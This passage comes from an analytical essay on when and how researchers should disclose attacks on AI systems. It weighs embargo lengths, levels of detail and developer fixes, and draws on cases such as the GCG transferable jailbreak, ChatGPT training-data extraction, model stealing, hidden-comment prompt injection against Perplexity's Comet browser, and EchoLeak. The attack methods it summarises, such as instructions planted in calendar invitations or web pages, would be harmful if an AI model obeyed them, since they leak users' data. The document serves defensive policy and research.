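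The model leaves out several things that could reverse these answers. It treats all attackers as equally skilled. If each of the 190 newcomers does a tenth as much damage as one of the original ten, the 200 attackers together do as much damage as 29 skilled ones, and the break-even point moves from 9 days to about 62. The model also omits users' precautions. If publication leads half the users to switch off the vulnerable feature, the break-even point doubles to 18 days.

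The table also omits factors that favour secrecy. If Alder fixes the flaw in 7 days but Birch takes 60, Birch's customers face another 12,000 attacker-days. Fixing a flaw also doesn't always end the danger. A criminal who has used a jailbreak to get instructions for a weapon keeps them after the developer blocks the jailbreak, so even a 7-day fix may come too late.

### Whom the defenders are

Computer specialists often say that there is no security through obscurity, while armies have long warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to work out when each is right. Peter Swire, a legal scholar, considered how much a disclosure tells attackers that they wouldn't otherwise have noticed, and how much it helps defenders improve or spread their defences. The combinations give four cases:

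| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military | Information sharing |

An army that publishes a map of its minefields helps the enemy and learns almost nothing in return. Programmers who publish their code may get thousands of people to look for mistakes in it, and on the open-source view this helps attackers little because they could have found the mistakes anyway. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) notes that Swire ranks these effects as high or low, without numbers. His model therefore doesn't clearly show whether to publish when disclosure would help both sides a lot, which is probably the usual case for a new attack on an AI system.

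His conclusions about defenders give more guidance. Disclosure helps them most when there are many of them, when nobody can tell them without also telling attackers, and when no one has the authority to make them all adopt a defence. It helps them least when they belong to a known, organised group that can share a secret safely.

How much publication helps defenders depends partly on the kind of attack. Only the developer can fix a jailbreak of a hosted model, and the finder knows whom to contact, even if the developer doesn't reply, so publishing the details reaches few other people who can defend against it. A prompt injection, by contrast, may work on thousands of assistants built by small companies, and no one has a list of them. Publication may be the only way to reach those companies, unless the few developers whose models they use can block the attack for all of them.

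Swire also explains why secrecy works better for a minefield than for a firewall. A hidden defence is most useful the first time someone attacks. Attackers who can easily try again learn from each attempt and eventually uncover the secret. Anyone can try thousands of prompts on a chatbot, so a developer shouldn't expect a jailbreak to stay undiscovered just because the first person to find it kept quiet. Account bans make secrecy more useful by making repeated attempts harder, but they don't protect an open-weight model, because attackers can test it on their own computers.

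Swire announced his article on the Full Disclosure mailing list in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004). Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, replied that he rejected Swire's claim that there is no necessary difference between physical security and computer security. Aitel wrote that you know if someone has stolen your chair but may not know if someone has hacked you. He thought the paper could do so much harm to legal doctrine that Swire should consider not publishing it.

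Aitel's chair is a good argument for telling victims about prompt injection. In Alder's case, the user sees no warning, so she can't report the theft or ask for a fix. If she learns what a malicious invitation looks like, she can at least search her calendar for one. That requires a description of the attack, but not necessarily a working copy.

### Why AI research may not behave like software

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing text, but held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called the staged release an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security. Two critics, both students at Brown University, built and released their own copy to show that a criminal could do the same. One of them compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so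 that is common for software flaws.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that both sides had borrowed arguments too freely from other fields. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw even if it isn't published. Other fields lack some or all of these features.

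Many large buildings have a master key that opens every door, and a 2003 article showed how to work out its shape from an ordinary key to one of the doors. The researcher, who came from computer security, admitted that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. A building's owner who read the article and understood the danger might still have to pay for hundreds of new locks.

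People can use AI to exploit habits that are hard to replace. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but somebody would have to monitor calls and deal with false alarms. Publishing a detector also helps forgers train their systems to evade it.

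Shevlane and Dafoe judge what publication adds by asking what attackers and defenders would have known without it. They say the attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the published knowledge but not to discover it. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a flaw. Ten experts find it themselves, 190 could use it if they had a written method, and 800 couldn't use it even with the method. Publication then raises the number of attackers from 10 to 200.

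But the break-even point also depends on how much detail the finder publishes. If the method is a paragraph that anyone can paste into a chatbot, the other 800 can use it too, and the break-even point falls from 9 days to 1.8. A general description might help only 20 of the 190, in which case 30 attackers would know the method and the break-even point would rise to 60 days. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that publishing ready-made code with a research paper mostly helps less capable people, because experts could write the code themselves after reading the paper.

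Defenders may also already know about an attack. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that defenders are sometimes large technology companies, whose own researchers are likely to make the same discovery. That weakens the case for publishing an attack to inform OpenAI or Google, but not the case for publishing it to inform the small companies that build on their models.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject one common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. If five groups make the same dangerous discovery and each expects one of the others to publish, all five may publish and none will feel responsible. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This seems right as a rule for a profession, though it is hard to follow for a researcher who knows that a rival is about to publish.

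They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which could outweigh the harm.

Their examples are mostly about using AI to attack people and institutions, whereas jailbreaks and prompt injections attack the AI system. Some of these attacks are therefore easier to defend against than cloned voices. The developer of a hosted model can protect every user at once, much as the owner of a website can. An open-weight model is more like the master-keyed lock, because copies of the flawed model are already all over the world.

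### Whether companies hurry

Economists have measured some of these effects for ordinary software. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to study how quickly companies fixed flaws. They estimated that disclosure made companies 137% more likely to release a patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Companies fixed severe flaws faster, and were slower to fix flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled. These figures come from a conference version of the study, which the team published in a journal in 2010 as *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*.

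This supports Schneier's claim that publicity makes companies act, but the effect is much smaller than in the attacker-days example, where publication brought the fix forward by 173 days. If it had brought the fix forward by 29 days, the 200 attackers would have had 151 days to use the flaw, or 30,200 attacker-days against 1,800 for silence. We can't tell from the average how a company that would otherwise have waited 180 days would respond, and such a company may have more room to hurry. Still, a fix within a week of publication would be unusual.

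The incentive probably carries over to AI, since AI companies also care about their reputations, but the resulting fixes may be less thorough. The study counted patches, which generally repair the flaw, whereas an AI developer rushing to answer bad publicity might block only the published prompt and leave the underlying trick working.

### Whether attackers take advantage

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied what attackers do by using honeypots, which are computers connected to the internet to attract attacks. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so attacks are easy to separate from normal traffic. The researchers matched traffic from 14 honeypots, recorded in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, to 328 randomly chosen flaws. Some of the flaws were still secret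 when the recordings began.

One study compared how attacks on published flaws and attacks on secret flaws changed from one period to the next. On average, publishing a flaw seemed to add 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and a patch for an already published flaw seemed to remove 0.48.

These averages appear to contain a mistake. In the paper's table, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 per day between the third and fourth periods, but the calculation counts this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the effect of publication drops to about 0.25 and the effect of the patch almost disappears. Arora and colleagues put more trust in a regression that allowed for differences between flaws. It showed an increase of 0.11 attacks a day after publication, which is small enough to be due to chance.

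A further analysis, which accounted for how long ago each flaw was published or patched, found that attacks jumped after publication and then slowly declined. Patching a published flaw reduced attacks, while patching a secret one led to a burst of them. But the analysis predicted dozens of attacks per computer per day, when the observed averages were below one, so its results are useful mainly for their direction. Attackers had used only 44 of the 328 flaws. The honeypots recorded attempts rather than damage, and couldn't capture attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

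When a company released a patch along with the announcement of a software flaw, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers study patches to learn how a flaw works. Attackers can't download and examine a change to a hosted AI model, so its developer can often fix a flaw without helping them this way.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws that researchers disclosed in full with flaws they disclosed in a limited way. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster, reached more of the possible targets and were more likely to start on any given day. A course summary from Temple University adds that the total volume of attacks was about the same. Full disclosure made the attacks happen earlier and shortened the time the flaw was useful to attackers.

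If that is right, the main harm of full disclosure for software is that people have less time to prepare, which is bad for slow organisations but not disastrous overall. The result depends on flaws becoming less useful to attackers over time, presumably because people patch their machines. A jailbreak of an open-weight model keeps working, so attackers could start earlier and also carry on for as long as they liked. There is therefore no reason to expect the total number of attacks to stay the same.

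### Attacks that came before disclosure

The studies of publication can't easily show what attackers were doing in secret. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, had better data because they worked for Symantec, the anti-virus company. They searched records of the files that had appeared on 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited known flaws. If a file appeared before the flaw became public, someone must have already known about the flaw. The data came from customers who had agreed to share it, according to The Register (2012).

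Researchers found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure between 2008 and 2011. Nobody had previously realised that 11 of them had been used this way. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and Threatpost's *Zero-Day Attacks Thrive for Months Before Disclosure* gives the range as 19 days to 30 months. Secrecy evidently didn't protect the victims, who had no warning during that time.

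But once the flaws became public, the number of attacks rose as much as 100,000-fold. That was the largest increase, not the average, and it was in attacks rather than attackers. If the number of attackers in the invented example grew 100,000-fold, the developer would have less than three minutes to release a fix before publishing did more harm than staying silent.

Supporters and opponents of publication can therefore both cite Bilge and Dumitras. The two findings are compatible if a few attackers use a secret flaw carefully, against chosen targets, and many more use it carelessly once it is public. Which is worse depends on who the targets are. The sample also includes only flaws that attackers had found, so a researcher can't use it to estimate how likely attackers are to have found hers.

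Nobody seems to have equivalent data for AI. A developer could do a simple test of Schneier's claim that attackers already know about vulnerabilities by searching its old logs for earlier uses of a newly reported jailbreak. This would work only for hosted models, since nobody keeps central logs of what people do with downloaded copies.

### Secret exploits or testing tools

In November 2025, two security specialists argued about whether red teams should publish the text of successful prompt injections. Disesdi Susanna Cox began the argument with *AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem*. OPSEC, or operational security, means keeping useful information from an opponent. Miessler replied that the question is whether these injections are more like zero-days or Metasploit modules. Metasploit is a public toolkit of ready-made exploits that professional testers use and criminals can use too.

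Cox objects to red teams that put libraries of prompts on the open internet. In her view, publishing a successful prompt makes nobody safer because there is no patch for it. Even if a company has blocked a published prompt, an attacker can keep varying it until a version gets through. She concludes that a firm with a public library endangers every client it has tested.

Miessler replies that people made the same complaint about Metasploit. Defenders need to know how attacks work, and they can reduce the risk even without a perfect fix. He also thinks serious attackers learned long ago to build programs that combine and vary prompts, and that better AI models are making this easy for everyone else. The testers he knows may share a technique or a category of attack, but they don't publish the prompts that worked on a customer's system.

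He accepts part of the comparison with zero-days. Security specialists generally agree that nobody should publish those immediately, and he calls it a "(nearly) decent" argument that prompt injections have no complete patch and that attackers move faster than defenders. But he thinks Cox has to show why prompts differ from other attack techniques that people share. He says he had his own AI system, a set of agents that argue over a question, research whether publishing such tools helps defenders. He reports that the mixed results leaned towards yes, but they are weak evidence about what attackers do.

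The replayed attacks from Gray Swan's 2025 contest give Cox some support, because they worked so well that a good library of attacks would clearly be useful to someone who couldn't have written them. Miessler can cite Nasr and colleagues, whose search program didn't need such a library, though they had expertise and a lot of computing power. The two results concern different attackers, and Miessler's claim that skilled attackers already know the techniques is compatible with Cox's worry about less skilled ones.

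Neither comparison fits every string. Attackers learn very little from a reworded version of a trick that has been on the internet for two years. If publication raises the number of attackers who know the trick from 190 to 200, attacker-days increase by about 5% even if the weakness is never fixed, and a modest benefit to defenders would offset that. A string that exploits a new weakness in products people are using is much closer to a zero-day. Publishing it could raise the number of attackers from 10 to 200, and without a fix they could keep using it indefinitely.

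Miessler's rule of holding back prompts that worked on customers' systems separates these cases only roughly, because a prompt from a public library may also work on a system nobody has tested, particularly if many companies use the same model. The red team would have to try the prompt on current products before publishing it, and again when new products come out.

The libraries may also help defenders less than Miessler suggests, because a fixed list of old attacks is a weak test of a defence. Defenders learn more from an explanation of why an attack works, which lets them write new versions. Unskilled attackers would prefer the exact text of an attack, which they can simply copy.

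## Choosing what to publish and when

The calendar researcher can stay silent, post the exact invitation, or publish one of several levels of detail in between. She can also give different people different amounts of detail on different dates.

### Degrees of detail

She could announce only that three calendar assistants have a security flaw and that she has reported it. She could add the class of flaw, prompt injection, and its effect, which is to send the user's appointments to a stranger. She could explain the method without a working example, by describing how an invitation can carry an instruction and why the assistants follow it. She could show a real invitation with the decisive words blacked out. Or she could post everything, including the exact invitation, her test program and the results of all her attempts.

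| Detail | Defenders | Rival developers | Scientists | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw exists | Users can switch the feature off | A reason to ask her for more | One more case to count | A hint about where to look |
| Class and effect | Users can look for signs of an attack | Can test their products for that kind of flaw | Can compare how common and serious such flaws are | A much narrower search |
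| Method, no working example | Can design against the trick and write their own tests | Can reproduce the attack with some work | Can test the explanation | Skilled attackers can rebuild it |
| Redacted examples | Can recognise an attack in their records | Can reproduce it sooner | Can see what a success looked like | Anyone able to fill the gap can use it |
| Full code and data | Get a ready-made test | Can check their products the same day | Can repeat the measurements | Anyone can copy it |

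Some of these gains don't depend on publication. If she knows which rival developers are affected, she can send them the invitation privately, so publishing the details mainly helps companies she has never heard of. Scientists need the invitation and the records to check her claim of 12 successes in 20 tries, but she could give them to those who ask and whose identity she can confirm.

Redaction protects less than it seems to when the missing part is ordinary language, because an attacker could have a chatbot write 100 sentences that might fill the gap and try them all in an afternoon. Redaction works better when the missing part is a string of odd characters that took a computer hours to find, since nobody is likely to guess it.

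A short disclosure can be more dangerous than a detailed one. A research paper with code contains far more information than one working prompt, but running the code may require a powerful computer and technical skill, while anyone can paste the prompt.

### Three disclosures from 2023 and 2024

Researchers who attacked well-known AI models have made different choices about what to publish and when. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the gradient attack GCG. A string found by GCG often made a model comply when added to a harmful request, and strings found on small open models also worked on commercial chatbots. Four months later, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) described a prompt that made ChatGPT print passages it had memorised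 from its training data. In March 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) described using ordinary paid queries to copy the final layer of two OpenAI models for under $20.

| | Transferable jailbreak | Training data | Model theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the team told first | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic | OpenAI, and the makers of the open models it studied | Every service it knew to be vulnerable, and several others |
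| Wait | Apparently a few days | 90 days | About 90 days |
| What it published | Method and code | Method and working prompt | Method and costs |
| What it held back | Some of the attack strings | Apparently nothing about the attack | The sizes of two models |
| What developers had fixed | Probably the exact strings | Unclear, but the team thought it safe to publish | Google and OpenAI had made the attack harder |

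Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr worked on all three papers, so the differences probably owe more to the flaws than to the researchers' principles.

The most obvious difference is the wait before publication. Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that the jailbreak team had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about its methods earlier in the week it published, which is very little notice by the usual standards of security research. But no one knew of a complete fix. Zico Kolter, a team member, told Metz that people could create as many of these attacks as they wanted in a short time. The companies could block particular strings within days, and another three months would probably not have produced much more.

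Zou and colleagues gave other reasons for publishing "in full". They said that similar techniques had already appeared in the literature, that any dedicated team would have found this one, and that handwritten jailbreaks were so common that another method did little extra harm "for the time being". The last reason was a reasonable one in July 2023, when a jailbroken chatbot could do little for a criminal that a search engine couldn't, but it would be a poor one in 2026, when some models can write exploits that few human experts could. Zou and colleagues expected the risk to grow as models began to act on their own.

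The paper released the code but held back some strings, which looks inconsistent because the code produces more strings. Holding them back did at least keep the attack from people who could paste a string but not program. The newspaper then printed one of the strings, which shows how little control researchers have over details once they have revealed them to anyone.

The team that studied ChatGPT followed a more conventional schedule. According to its blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, Nasr noticed on 11 July 2023 that a certain kind of prompt made the chatbot behave strangely. On 31 July the team found that some of the strange output matched text in a public dataset. It sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. A short note on 31 July would have given OpenAI an extra month.

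In a footnote, Nasr and colleagues mention that several other researchers independently discovered the same trick in early August, and that at least one posted about it on Twitter. None of them realised that the model was reproducing its training data. The method was therefore public before OpenAI received any report, and the embargo protected only the knowledge of what it did. That was still useful, because someone who thinks a chatbot's output is nonsense has no reason to search it for telephone numbers. But it also means that the details of an attack can become public before anyone discloses what the attack does.

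In the model theft, the team published its method but withheld the width of two versions of GPT-3.5. Width gives a rough idea of a model's size, and OpenAI wanted it kept secret. The team had asked OpenAI's permission before copying anything, and it deleted the data afterwards. It also notified services that weren't vulnerable, in case someone found a variant that worked on them. According to its blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team sent the notices in December 2023 and published only after Google had changed its systems and OpenAI had followed on 3 March.

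That flaw was the easiest of the three to fix, because the attack relied on two features of the programming interface that developers could stop customers from combining. Blocking the combination makes the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered one of the features, so its models weren't exposed. OpenAI could easily block the prompt used on ChatGPT, but the model would still have memorised the data. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) used two new attacks to recover thousands of training examples from popular commercial models.

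### A browser disclosure in 26 days

More recent disclosures have often been faster. In 2025 Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a web browser, reported in *Agentic Browser Security* that the AI assistant in Comet, a rival browser from Perplexity, followed instructions hidden in the pages it summarised. In their demonstration, a user who asked for a summary of a Reddit discussion lost control of their Perplexity account because of hidden instructions in one comment.

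Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity made a first fix on 27 July, and a day later Brave found that it was incomplete. On 11 August Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish. When it tested again on 13 August, the flaw seemed to be gone. Brave published on 20 August, 26 days after the report. Tests after publication showed that Perplexity had not fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

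Chaikin and Sahib had therefore explained a method that still partly worked, though they had good reason to believe it no longer did. Brave also stood to gain from a competitor's embarrassment. Its dated timeline lets readers judge whether Brave gave Perplexity a fair chance, and more disclosures should include one. Other developers may have benefited too. Sahib claims on his website, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its browser.

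One flaw can also affect several large developers at once. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*) reported such a flaw to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Willison (2026) quotes their statement that all the companies acknowledged the report and that the attacks then stopped working.

### Transluce's 60-day rule

Researchers who regularly find flaws may prefer to settle these questions in advance. Transluce, the non-profit lab whose safe-harbour exception was discussed earlier, published version 1.0 of its disclosure policy on 27 August 2026. The policy treats security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws differently.

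Transluce treats a problem as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, able to cause concrete harm soon by giving malicious people meaningful help, and feasible to correct with a specific technical fix. This covers conventional break-ins and a small minority of safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks or help with biological weapons. Transluce will generally tell the developer first and publish within 60 days, waiting longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. It may also warn companies that host the affected model and other developers whose models might have the same flaw.

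For behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation, deception and responses that harm users' mental health, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether delaying publication would protect the public. If it found that a chatbot encourages users' delusions, for example, a criminal would gain almost nothing from knowing this, but a worried parent could choose another product. An embargo would therefore mostly protect the company's sales.

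The distinction is sensible, but some flaws are hard to classify. A universal jailbreak of an open-weight model is the kind of severe problem that the policy is meant to treat as a security vulnerability, though it arguably fails the third condition because no fix can reach copies that people have already downloaded. An exception addresses most of the danger by allowing Transluce to withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good. Transluce mentions open-weight models as a case where this is especially likely. It may also give developers more detail than it gives the public.

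Another exception allows the red team to withhold some attack strings from the developer. Suppose it has 20 strings that work and sends the developer 15. If none of the 15 work on the repaired model but four of the other five still do, the developer has probably blocked particular wordings without fixing the underlying weakness. Withholding strings also leaves the developer with fewer examples to learn from.

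0DIN, the bounty programme for AI models, follows a very different schedule, giving paying customers "hundreds of days" of early access to reports that are still hidden from the public. Its *Public Disclosures* page lists 92 published reports and gives a count of 790 hidden ones, so the public can see about one in ten. Each published entry includes the type of flaw, a severity, a score and a description of the trick in a sentence or two, but not the working prompt.

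Swire's model suggests a reason to tell an organised group of defenders about a flaw before everyone else. But 0DIN sells early access, which gives it a reason to keep reports hidden for longer than safety requires. A small company that can't afford a subscription may wait most of a year to hear of a flaw in its own product, unless a vendor fixes it first. Transluce's sixty days may be too short for some fixes, but unlike 0DIN, Transluce earns no income from delay.

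### Whether AI tools make embargoes pointless

All these periods are useful only if a flaw stays secret long enough for someone to use the time. On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, questioned whether it would in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), a post to the public mailing list oss-security. He described an endless flood of reports from people using language models to search for flaws. He was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find the same flaws, which would make an embargo largely pointless.

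Several people who replied agreed with him. Bachmeyer (2026) argued that a model that finds a bug for an honest researcher can also find it for a criminal, so people should treat such flaws as already public. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, added that his team was receiving duplicate reports from independent groups during the embargo period. Tarreau (2026) said he now releases each fix immediately and leaves unnecessary details out of the accompanying notes.

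How much difference could this make? In *Taking Stock*, a second party had found 9.5% of Chrome flaws within three months of the first report. Call it 10% in 90 days, and suppose the chance is the same every day. The chance that somebody else finds the flaw within *t* days is then

1 − 0.9^(*t*/90).

If AI tools made such discoveries ten times as frequent (an invented figure), the exponent would be ten times as large.

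| Embargo | Chance of a second finder | With discoveries ten times as frequent |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2% | 15% |
| 60 days | 7% | 50% |
| 90 days | 10% | 65% |

Someone else would then usually know of the flaw before a 90-day embargo ended. But Bachmeyer goes too far in treating a second finder as equivalent to publication. In the attacker-days example, publication raised the number of attackers from 10 to 200. One more finder raises it to 11 if he is a criminal who keeps the flaw to himself, and leaves it at 10 if he also reports the flaw. Frequent rediscovery is therefore a strong reason to fix flaws sooner, but a weaker reason to publish details before a fix exists.

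Tarreau's practice fits this well, since he publishes the fix at once but says little about the flaw. It requires a fix that he can write quickly. Dahlman (2026) pointed out that language models speed up the discovery of flaws more than they speed up secure repairs, and that ending embargoes doesn't produce fixes. Making every report urgent would interrupt the same few maintainers more often and slow them down. He also thought that if someone found a flaw with a small model on a home computer, others would probably find it soon, whereas they may not if the search cost tens of thousands of dollars. Tarreau was less reassured by the high cost of a search, because a determined attacker can run a small model many times.

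Stanley replied the next day that his projects already limit embargoes to 90 days but were struggling to handle so many reports in private. Overworked people were leaking details by accident, and some developers were pasting secret reports into public chatbots to get help with the fixes. If he made a report public on arrival, far more people could work on it. Colleagues who preferred the existing system told him that new information takes about six months to get into a public model, longer than any of his embargoes, and that searching with these models is still slow and expensive. He decided, for the time being, to keep flaws secret only when necessary.

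In May, Coopersmith (2026) wrote that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several internet name servers seemed to share Stanley's doubts. A contributor writing as ROI AI (2026) disagreed. He had reported a dozen problems to OpenStack, one of Stanley's projects, and said that no one had called any of them a duplicate. He was upset that the project had made one serious flaw public, and said he wouldn't have reported it if he had known it would do so. If many finders feel this way, shorter embargoes could lead to fewer reports.

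Nobody in the thread gave a count of duplicates, so the size of the change is unknown. The thread was also about flaws in ordinary software. Jailbreaks may be at least as easy to rediscover, since other people found the trick in the ChatGPT case within about a month. But hosted models are often quicker to fix, so a short embargo is easier to meet. Sixty days seems generous for blocking a known prompt injection but may be too short for retraining a model, so a fixed limit works best with an extension for developers who can show progress.

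### A decision procedure

A researcher with a new finding can work through the following questions, ideally before she has written anything for the public.

1. Who can fix the flaw, and would the fix reach the copies people are using?
2. Who else is affected? They should all hear on the same day, in full detail.
3. How soon is someone else likely to find it? A cheap, quick discovery or signs of real attacks call for a shorter embargo.
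4. What could users do to protect themselves if they had a warning?
5. Starting from the least detail, what does each further degree give defenders that they couldn't get privately, and how many more attackers would it create?
6. On what date will she publish, and what would make her change it?

**The calendar hijack.** Alder, Birch and Cedar all run their assistants on their own servers, so each can fix the flaw for all its users. The researcher sends all three the exact invitation on the same day and tells them she will publish after 60 days. She doesn't want to wait longer because she found the attack by hand in an afternoon, and others could too. If she hears that somebody is stealing calendars this way, she will warn users immediately.

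Alder fixes the flaw in two weeks and Birch in five, but Cedar never replies. On day 60, with Cedar's users still exposed, she has to decide what to say. Suppose Cedar would take another 180 days to fix the flaw if she kept quiet. With ten attackers, that is 1,800 attacker-days. Suppose also that any public warning leads half of Cedar's users to disconnect their calendars, which halves the harm each attacker can do.

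| What she publishes | Attackers | Adjusted for users who disconnect | Cedar must fix it within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class and effect | 12 | 6 | 300 days |
| General method | 30 | 15 | 120 days |
| Exact invitation | 200 | 100 | 18 days |

The last column is the break-even point, 1,800 divided by the adjusted number of attackers. All the numbers are invented, including the two extra attackers who work out the trick from a short warning, but they show why she shouldn't treat publication as one decision. Naming the class and effect helps even if Cedar doesn't hurry, because the break-even point is 300 days and Cedar would have taken only 180 anyway. Whether publishing the general method helps depends on how quickly Cedar responds. Posting the invitation would be reckless, because Cedar hasn't answered an email in two months.

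So on day 60 she announces that invitations can make some assistants leak calendars, that Alder and Birch have fixed the flaw, and that she knows of no fix from Cedar. She offers the invitation privately to any company with a similar product. Once she has confirmed that Cedar has fixed the flaw, she can publish the method, which will help small developers she couldn't contact. She may still hold back the exact wording, since some of those developers will need time to act.

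Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak prompt that gets Elm, an invented open-weight model, to answer dangerous questions about biology. Elm's developer can train the next version to resist it, and companies that host Elm can screen prompts with a classifier. Neither step changes the copies on people's own computers, so waiting 60 or 90 days doesn't make the prompt safer to post.

Before deciding, he should find out what the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. People with some skill can already retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing, and they sometimes share the altered copies. If an altered Elm is easy to find and gives the same answers, his prompt gives attackers little new, and he can explain the method to other scientists with less concern. He should leave out the model's answers in any case.

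He should also ask the developers of hosted models to try the prompt, because it may work on their models too, as GCG's strings did. If it works on a more capable hosted model, the capability gain could be much larger, but its developer can fix the flaw for everyone, so an embargo becomes useful again.

If no altered copy is available and specialists think Elm's answers would really help someone make a weapon, he should tell the developer, the hosting companies and the relevant government body everything. A few weeks later he can tell the public that Elm's safeguards fail on dangerous biology questions, so that companies building on it know to add their own. He should leave the method and the prompt out of the public version and set no date for releasing them. He might reconsider if altered copies become common or if the model becomes so outdated that its answers no longer help anyone. A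 new version that resists the prompt wouldn't be reason enough, because the prompt would still work on the old one.

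## Fixing the flaw and testing the fix

In the calendar example, Alder fixed its flaw in two weeks and Birch in five, but Birch may have made the better repair. An engineer at Alder could have blocked the researcher's exact invitation in an afternoon, but a thief could easily get past that block by rewording the invitation. Changing what the assistant can do with a calendar takes longer and may annoy customers, but it can also stop new malicious invitations.

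### The repairs open to a developer

Developers have five main ways to respond, and they often combine them. The times below are rough because they depend on the product and on how much the developer tests a change before releasing it.

| Repair | Typical time | What it can stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update a classifier | Days to weeks | The reported technique and some variations | More harmless requests refused |
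| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Many related attacks, even where no classifier is running | Computing, new tests and possibly new flaws |
| Limit what an agent may read or do | Hours to switch a feature off, months to redesign it | Every attack that needs the permission | A less useful product |
| Monitor use | Days to add a rule | Misuse that takes many attempts | Staff time and users' privacy |
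| Close accounts | Minutes | One attacker, until he opens another account | Honest users banned by mistake |

Developers usually change the classifier first, because they can do so without changing the model behind it. When Anthropic did this for Fable 5, the classifier also blocked more ordinary coding requests. Retraining the model is slower, but it matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the classifier.

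Monitoring and account closures work best against someone who is still developing an attack. Suppose he needs 600 attempts to find a jailbreak, and half of them trigger a warning. If the developer closes an account after ten warnings, he will go through about 30 accounts. Someone who copies a finished jailbreak from the internet may need only one attempt. Closing accounts is also nearly useless against prompt injection, because the thief who sends the invitation doesn't need an account with Alder. The suspicious activity appears in the victim's account, so closing it would punish the victim.

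### Filters and permissions

The researcher's invitation worked on Alder's assistant 60% of the time. Suppose a new classifier blocks 99% of the invitations that would have worked, which cuts the rate to 0.6%. A thief who sends 100,000 invitations would still get about 600 calendars. If he finds a wording that the classifier doesn't recognise, his success rate could return to 60%.

Alder could instead program the app to send appointments only to people the user has chosen. A malicious invitation might still trick the model into trying to send the calendar to a stranger, but the app would block the attempt. The invitation's wording wouldn't affect this limit, because ordinary software enforces it without reading the invitation. If the programmers have made no mistake, the limit makes this kind of theft impossible, whereas the classifier only makes it less likely.

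Alder has to build the limit into the software around the model. If it only instructs the model never to send calendars to strangers, an attacker can try to persuade the model to ignore the instruction, and Alder can again only estimate how likely that is to work. The limit prevents only one kind of harm. An attacker could still trick the assistant into deleting appointments or giving its user the wrong time for a meeting.

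Willison explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) that an attacker can steal data when a system has access to private information, reads material from untrusted sources and can send information out. Removing any one of these stops the theft. An email assistant needs access to private mail, and most of its incoming messages come from other people, so its developer will usually have to restrict its ability to send information out. Asking the user to approve each outgoing message lets the assistant keep sending mail, but people who approve 30 messages a day may stop reading them.

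Permission limits do much less against jailbreaks that ask for information. If a chatbot tells someone how to make a poison, the harm comes from the answer itself, so the developer has no separate action to forbid.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can read the emails and files its user can read. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that could let an outsider steal some of this material by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. If she later asked Copilot a question and it used the email to answer, private data could leave the company as the answer appeared on her screen.

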